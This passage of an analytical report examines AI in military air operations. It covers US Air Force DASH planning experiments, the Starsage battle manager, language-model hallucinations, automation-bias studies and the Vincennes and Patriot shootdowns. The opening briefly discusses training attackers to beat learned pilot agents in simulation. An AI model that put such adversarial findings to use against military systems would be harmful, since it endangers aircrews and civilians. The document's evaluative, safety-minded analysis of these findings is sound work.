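Each policy learns with a different α, and in flight the software keeps shifting towards the policy that has worked best recently. The reported routes were shorter, and more flights were conflict-free, than with fixed policies. But the obstacle follows a preset route, so the result is evidence about bad data and not about an enemy who reacts.

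An attack found in simulation can fail in the air because of the sim-to-real gap, which DARPA (2023) also acknowledged in early X-62A flights. The gap would be wider for an opponent with only a rough copy of the aircraft and its software, so the evidence does not show that learned pilots are easy to beat. But it does show that victories over a fixed set of opponents are poor evidence of safety. A developer can learn more by freezing the agent, training new attackers against it and reporting how often they win, as the Go researchers did.

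### Three planning experiments in Las Vegas

A planning tool rarely faces an opponent who moves against it in real time, and a person usually sees its output before anyone acts. It typically fails by leaving something out of the plan. The best public figures come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of sprints in which companies and military programmers build tools in about two weeks and test them with air battle managers.

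| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Errors on a par with people's; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's; one tool at 70% |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up courses of action for wider problems | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97%; people 48% |

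SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts the second and third experiments in September and December, but dated Air Force photographs place them in July and September.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports that American and Canadian crews took part in the first DASH sprint. A release carried by Soldier Systems Daily gives the results, including a threefold gain in the number of valid solutions. In the release, Colonel Christopher Cannon added that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone. He called errors on a par with people's "not bad for a week's worth of coding". The threefold gain does not show what share of the solutions were valid, because a tool can produce more good answers and more bad ones at the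 same time.

In the second experiment, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A single adjustment to one algorithm raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

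If 70 per cent of its solutions are valid, a tool that offers 300 solutions to a problem offers about 90 bad ones. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check the 6,000 produced in an hour. In practice, the software must rank the solutions and the person must look at only a few. The share of valid solutions is therefore only a rough guide to how often the chosen plan is sound, which is the figure that matters in combat.

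### Did the general and the press releases disagree?

Days after the Air Force announced the DASH 2 results, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Air Force team that ran the series, gave a more cautious account at a conference. He said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The outlet calculated that the software was 400 times as fast, measured in plans per second. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120.

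Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*), the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to improve.

His account and the release are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis. Accuracy "on par" with people's is not a high standard if people also produce many unusable plans, and the release mentions a tool whose recommendations were invalid 30 per cent of the time. Neither gives the share of plans that failed, for people and for each tool, under one definition of failure, which a reader would need to compare the accounts properly.

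The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. Anybody would notice an instruction to send tanks on an air mission, but using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day looks reasonable to a person who is not thinking about the weather.

### What the 97 per cent measured

The DASH 3 results, released in January 2026, look like a decisive improvement. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent for American, Canadian and British crews. DASH 3 also posed a broader range of problems than DASH 2, including moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship.

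Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, described the experiment's limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not ships or spacecraft, and one had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified imitations of their usual systems. The 48 per cent therefore measures how people performed in an unfamiliar job, and experienced planners doing their usual work on their own systems would probably do better.

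People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer works. The software remembered all of it, while the crews forgot or misremembered parts, and that advantage would probably last into combat. But the 97 per cent score reflects preparation as well as the tool itself, because the company behind it had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance so that the tool could use them.

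It is also the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and picking the best tool after the event overstates how good it is. If seven tools were each right 90 per cent of the time and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right is about 76 per cent. The 90 per cent and the 30 plans are invented, since Henley does not give the other six teams' results or the number of plans. Henley also does not say who judged viability or whether they knew which plans came from software.

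The experiment may not have tested the weakness that Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, and Henley reports that organisers instead added it by hand, as closed airfields or delays. A tool could handle a closed airfield correctly and still send an infrared weapon into cloud. A higher score on DASH 3 is therefore not evidence that developers fixed that error, and the tasks differ too much to compare the scores of 70 and 97 per cent directly.

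Even when 97 per cent of plans are good, a person still has to check them, because a set of ten will contain at least one bad plan about 26 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and no later step caught an earlier error, about 67 per cent of the finished plans would be free of mistakes. Later steps might catch some errors, but they might also build on others.

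The Air Force began combining tools in May 2026, when an experiment called MASH joined software from the first three events, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results showed faster decisions and that analysis was continuing. Another DASH followed in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the workload data from that event but does not report what share of the plans were usable, so the evidence for the 2025 improvement still comes from one tool in one experiment.

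### Starsage and the fighter pilots

In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested Starsage, an AI air battle manager made by the company Raft, during a joint exercise. It advised pilots of F-16, F/A-18 and F-35 aircraft in flight, according to Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*. Raft had shown the system processing simulated radar, data-link, chat and voice feeds at a DASH event that April, according to Intelligence Community News' *Raft demos StarSage and [R] AIMS*.

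According to Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025), pilots consulted Starsage to confirm that they were on the right flight path and to get faster reports of nearby enemy aircraft. This use was narrower than headlines about taking directions from AI suggested. Raft's chief executive claimed that response times fell from minutes to seconds, but the claim came without a count of wrong or missed reports.

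If software takes over the human battle manager's reports, the pilot gets them faster but may lose the chance to check by voice with a second person who could question a track. A useful trial would count the false or late tracks that pilots received from Starsage and from human battle managers in the same airspace.

### Invented facts and missing ones

Large language models can invent facts, or "hallucinate", a risk that older planning software does not have. They generate text by predicting likely next words, and a made-up missile range can be as likely as a true one. A battle plan might include a tanker that does not exist, or give the wrong probability that a real jammer will defeat a radar.

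There is little public evidence of hallucinations in military planning. The error Claude described in DASH 2 was an omission, although The War Zone put "hallucinations" in its headline. The weapon existed, but the software had failed to allow for the weather. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but he warned that the risk remained, particularly with language models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

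The setting made hallucinations less likely because the tools worked from a 20-page briefing that people had checked. Breaking Defense describes tying a model to verified data as a well-established way to reduce hallucinations. In a war, reports arrive late, contradict one another and use abbreviations that mean different things to different units, so a good result on a checked briefing is weak evidence of how the tools would perform there.

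The count of zero is also hard to interpret because Henley does not say how many outputs the evaluators checked. Zero in 100 independent checks would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3 per cent.

Software can catch invented facts more easily than omissions. A simple program can compare every aircraft, weapon and range in a plan with the approved list and reject anything that does not match. It can also check for cloud before approving an infrared weapon, but only if someone has written that rule and supplied the weather data. The program will miss an omission that nobody anticipated, so the battle manager will receive an incomplete plan in which every listed fact is correct.

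## Why do people accept wrong automated advice or reject good advice?

A battle manager who misses cloud that the planning software didn't account for makes an omission error, while one who approves a wrong target that the software recommended makes a commission error. Psychologists have measured both since the 1990s, mostly by giving people simulated instruments and an aid that is sometimes wrong. Other experiments have tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

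### How advice takes the place of checking

A label on the display saves a pilot the work of weighing the evidence for a track's identity, and many people stop searching for evidence once they have an answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, quote an older description of automated advice as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is that the system is usually right.

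Some people do look at the conflicting evidence but give it too little weight or fail to take it in. They may also misremember what they saw. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were prone to remember cues that they had expected but that had not appeared. A pilot's sincere account of a mistake is therefore weak evidence of what the display showed.

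Automated advice can also draw people's attention away from the instruments it summarises and make them feel less responsible for watching those instruments. One early experiment found signs of both effects.

### Eighty students and a fallible monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers in two groups, according to *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

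The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

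| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without the aid. Subtracting the rows shows that they gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed.

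The students would have done better without the aid if an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This ratio is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. In air combat, firing on an airliner because of a wrong label would do far more harm than most of the small errors an aid prevents.

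Blind faith in the aid does not explain why the students followed it, because they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, but it was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions.

People's sense of responsibility may better explain why they accept wrong advice. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. Mosier and colleagues similarly found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Imposing accountability on pilots, however, made no significant difference.

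If responsibility is part of the explanation, a second person could increase errors, because each might rely on the other, or reduce them, because two people are checking. Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and found no significant difference between individuals and pairs in either kind of error. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result applies to a colleague who is busy with other work. An air battle manager is usually busy too, and may see the same wrong label as the pilot.

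### When the machine is nearly always right

The standard account of attention's role in these errors comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that omission and commission errors both depend on where people direct their attention. When several tasks compete, people look less at the one that automation seems to be handling and more at those they must do by hand. Both experts and novices did this, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone does not prevent it.

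Checking less is often sensible. Suppose p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of checking, including the neglect of other tasks. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c.

With d = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 2, checking is worthwhile only if the advice is wrong more than 2.5 per cent of the time. If these values are accurate, an operator whose software errs on 1 per cent of tracks is right to leave most labels unchecked. But if an unfamiliar radar raises the error rate, p, to 15 per cent, an operator who keeps the same habits will check too few labels, and the display may not show that the rate has changed.

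*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes the same danger in medicine. Clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. In an unfamiliar case, a learned system may give a confident wrong answer to a doctor who has stopped considering alternatives.

The main evidence about reliability comes from a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), quoted in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). People made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one that varied between high and low accuracy. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy.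 People have a reason to keep checking an aid that visibly performs badly at times, whatever its average accuracy.

A less vigilant operator can let fewer errors through if the aid is more accurate. If an aid gets 10 of 100 tracks wrong and its operator catches 6, then 4 errors get through. If a better aid gets 2 of 100 wrong and its operator catches neither, only 2 get through. The second operator looks worse in an experiment that counts only responses to wrong advice. An air force might still prefer the second aid, unless an opponent can make it fail far more often than it did in peacetime.

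The evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested people who prescribed drugs with computerised alerts and found both omission and commission errors. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, harder tasks and interruptions had no effect on these errors. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites research in which automation bias was strongest under time pressure, in ambiguous cases and when the condition was rare. A rare condition is similar to a hostile track on a quiet patrol, where few tracks are hostile.

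### When rejecting advice is an error

People may reject good advice from a system they have seen fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that distrust grows after such a failure, even if the system is normally very reliable. People also become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Those who trust their own ability may dismiss correct advice, while those who doubt themselves may blame themselves for a bad system's errors and keep relying on it. Kahn and colleagues regard the USS Vincennes' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of rejecting good advice, because in their account the crew overrode a correct identification.

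Turning down advice is not always a bias, and neither is taking it. Suppose a person and an adviser must each call an aircraft friendly or hostile. The person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

If the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, a person who is right 52 per cent of the time should nearly always switch to its answer when they disagree, because the adviser will be right in 79 per cent of those cases. For a person who is right 77 per cent of the time, that figure is only 54 per cent. Two people with the same opinion of an AI system can therefore reasonably treat its advice very differently, which complicates any comparison between groups with different skills.

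### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared American officer cadets with members of the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point completed an online aircraft identification test. The director of a compulsory course had invited 529 cadets, and the 45 per cent who took part earned a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

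Each participant learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback and no time limit, then classified ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. An adviser then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep their first answer or switch.

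The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not switch.

The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier pictures, because a hidden feature in the harder ones could make the answer impossible to verify.

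| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. If about half the advice was wrong, as random assignment would suggest, the rates roughly double to 7.8 and 18.0 per cent. The figures in the last row differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that used only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

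An air force should plan with the higher rates, because they measure how often people follow the software's advice when it is wrong. By this measure, cadets followed about one wrong identification in twelve and civilians more than one in six. The size of the gap is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 errors. In the statistical model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the civilians', with a 95 per cent range from 0.19 to 0.81.

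### How much of the 44 per cent was distrust?

Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion when people did not switch after correct advice. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that whatever made the cadets resist wrong advice did not make them accept correct advice.

That reading is doubtful, because the count probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures and received AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, which would give about 519 easier trials with advice. The analysis covered 516, so it seems to include all such trials, not only those where the cadet and the AI disagreed. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse.

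If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, or nearly 90 per cent. This also suggests that most had been right from the start, because the rate would be remarkably high among people who disagreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. To measure aversion, they would have to count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the cadet's first answer.

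### What might explain the cadets' advantage

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is the firmer result, but military training is only one possible cause. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent during practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to follow almost any adviser that seemed competent. Some of what the study calls automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

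A gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores. But five pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably accounts for only part of the groups' difference in skill. A stronger test would be to train both groups until they identified aircraft equally well, then give them the same wrong advice.

The groups were also surveyed at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI errors familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison remains valid because the pictures had not changed and identifying them requires no knowledge of technology. But this does not address whether attitudes to AI had changed. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians leaned the other way. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been more sceptical too. The groups also differed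 in nationality and sex. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians.

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Among the civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded confidence, and in service it would usually be sensible. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who trusts certified software is relying on the certification tests, which may not have included the conditions of the war.

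The task was also far from air combat. The participants were cadets, not pilots, and they looked at still pictures with no other work competing for their attention. The study therefore hardly tests Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which depends on such competition. It also did not measure omission errors, such as a pilot failing to notice an unlabelled aircraft, because the cadets could correct an answer only after advice arrived.

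### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 people in all, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, those who know a little to rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This prediction comes from research on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know.

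The results broadly fitted this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more background but levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and descriptions of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

The high end of the curve is less certain than a sample of 9,000 would suggest. Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity, experience and knowledge into one index, but only 25 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly, according to Kahn and colleagues. High scorers had mostly reported hearing about AI or using it, and few had shown that they understood it. An operator who uses an identification system every day could therefore score highly without knowing when it fails.

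The later study gives the curve little support. Among the cadets and young civilians who received wrong advice, background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed it. The analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a rise that then levelled off.

The West Point cadets performed the identification task much better than comparable civilians and followed wrong advice less than half as often. This undermines Horowitz and Kahn's justification for surveying the public, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform the task differently. Their survey is therefore more useful for showing what can influence reliance on AI than for predicting how often a trained operator will follow wrong advice.

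### False cues and 2.5 seconds to answer

With much less time to decide, people followed false advice far more often. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people looked for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A marker over each object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. They knew the AI was imperfect, but not that the researchers had deliberately made some of its cues wrong.

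In poor light, participants averaged about 84 per cent accuracy over all trials but only 43.5 per cent when the cue was wrong. The overall averages imply that about one cue in six was wrong, so the AI was right often enough to seem worth following. Because every object carried a cue, the experiment cannot show how many of the same objects people would have misjudged without one. Late answers counted as misses, which may have lowered the scores.

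The researchers then combined the recorded answers to simulate teams. A majority vote of eight people was right 99 per cent of the time with correct cues, but with wrong cues it was right only 42.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a team of two. Voting improves accuracy only when the members are usually right, and here one false cue had pushed most of them towards the same wrong answer. The members never talked to each other, so the simulation leaves out the chance that one would persuade the others.

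After a wrong cue, participants were right only about 58 per cent of the time, even when they reported very high confidence. A commander would therefore learn little about which answers to distrust by asking such operators how sure they were.

Baker and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain. When people followed a wrong cue, their early visual response still differed between targets and non-targets. The researchers conclude that participants had registered the object correctly and that the cue changed their judgement at a later stage. If so, they discounted what they saw rather than failing to look. The finding rests on only 17 people and needs repeating with a larger group.

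### Blaming the wrong adviser

Experience might teach people how far to trust an AI system, but only if they can tell which advice caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) tested this with 26 video-game players who commanded a simulated carrier group. One AI adviser recommended how many of their five aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. The players had 30 seconds for each decision and waited up to seven minutes to see the final score.

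Players changed their approach more after a bad result than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss, and tended to blame one adviser even when its advice had little to do with it. They could therefore become averse to a good adviser and keep relying on a bad one.

Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisers only in the easiest games, so it is hard to tell from their experiment how this depends on the quality of the advice. But the basic difficulty would be greater in air combat. A pilot may use a fused picture, a weapon recommendation and an uncrewed jet in the same engagement, and may never learn whether a track that vanished was destroyed, or whether it was hostile.

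### Experts and time pressure

Most of these findings come from people without professional expertise in the task. The table compares the conditions in the experiments closest to aviation.

| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | Gauges reset after 10 seconds | Constant tracking with a joystick |
| Mosier and colleagues | Pilots | That of the flight scenario | Flying the aircraft |
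| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | None |
| Baker and colleagues | 17 adults, average age 24 | 2.5 seconds | None, as the drone flew itself |
| Parakh and Feigh | 26 video-game players | 30 seconds per decision | Balancing attack and defence |

The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment are the only participants in the table who were doing their own job. The experiment is good evidence that professional skill does not eliminate automation bias, but it predates learned combat systems and is little help in estimating how often a pilot today would accept a wrong label.

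Two medical trials provide more recent evidence about experts and learned systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a trial in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with the system's help, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the increase in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases. These trials show that experts can be misled, but neither account mentions a deadline of a few seconds, so they don't show how experts perform at the speed of an air engagement.

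The US Air Force's DASH experiments came closer to those conditions, but the published results do not show how often air battle managers accepted unworkable plans or rejected good ones.

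## What do mistaken shootdowns show about automated air defence?

The experiments on automation bias mostly used students, cadets and simulated instruments. Investigations of mistaken shootdowns record what trained crews did with real weapons when they believed they were under attack. Most of these crews operated missiles from ships or the ground, but like fighter pilots, they had to decide whether a track was friendly or hostile.

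The cases below involve different kinds of mistake. A crew may over-trust the system by accepting a wrong automated label when available evidence contradicts it. The crew may also overlook or misread correct data. Or the evidence that would have exposed the error may be missing or wrong, so that even a sceptical crew might have fired.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles against them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and his superiors' comments. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, so he could compare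 the computers' records with the crew's memories.

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Over the previous month, US ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

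Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown–assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code on a separate readout and reported a possible F-14. A colleague then added "F-14" to the track on the large screen the captain used.

The Airbus had never sent that code. The readout picked up replies from a patch of sky. The operator had to move that patch by hand, and he had left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

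The crew also came to believe that the aircraft was diving towards them.

| | Ship's data tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | From 6,000 to 10,000 feet, and falling by several accounts |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF codes | Mode III code 6760 only | Military Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675 |

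The sailor who kept reporting a falling altitude had a readout that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously makes the data fit that expectation. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The sailor might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two figures himself.

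The high speed may have come from another aircraft. The airliner's track number was first 4474 and later changed to 4131. By two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away that was flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up its data for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but a sailor could still have looked up the old number.

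Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had told his headquarters that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. An officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The reports of falling altitude began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

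Rogers relied on his air warfare officer, who relied on the sailors reporting to him. The officer could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The crew therefore relied too much on one another's reports and too little on the machine's data.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. He concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's command and decision computers. General George Crist, then the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

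Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error had changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's mistakes would not have saved the airliner, because the danger came from presuming that an unidentified aircraft was an enemy.

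The crew's mistakes also shaped the first official account. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's investigation contradicted all three claims.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Some later writers treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of people overruling a correct machine. In the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly describe the identification as correct in their study of West Point cadets.

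The Navy's investigation supports only half of that claim. Aegis recorded the climb correctly, but it first labelled the aircraft "unknown–assumed enemy". Crowe wrote in his comments on the report that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement.

The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because all aircraft can send Mode III codes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and sometimes followed commercial routes. The climb was better evidence against an attack, though Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked within the next nine miles.

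The display also made the correct data easy to miss. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to look at a smaller readout on a console. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screen, and Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, interpreted the same aircraft correctly. Some operators saw a Mode III code and a climbing aircraft and judged it to be an Iranian pilgrim flight. The captain also decided it was no threat. But the officer responsible for tactical decisions did not recall hearing about the pilgrim flight.

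The comparison with the Sides shows that a crew could have reached the right answer from the evidence available in those minutes. It is not quite fair to the Vincennes, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it. Still, the Vincennes shootdown is mainly a case of a crew disregarding correct data. It is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because Aegis never identified the aircraft to them as an airliner.

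### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

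In this case the software produced the wrong label. The display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

Patriot's software classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to land. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

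When friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile missiles, most of the tracks a system labels as missiles can be friendly aircraft, even if its criteria misclassify only a small share of those aircraft.

The crew also had an incomplete picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

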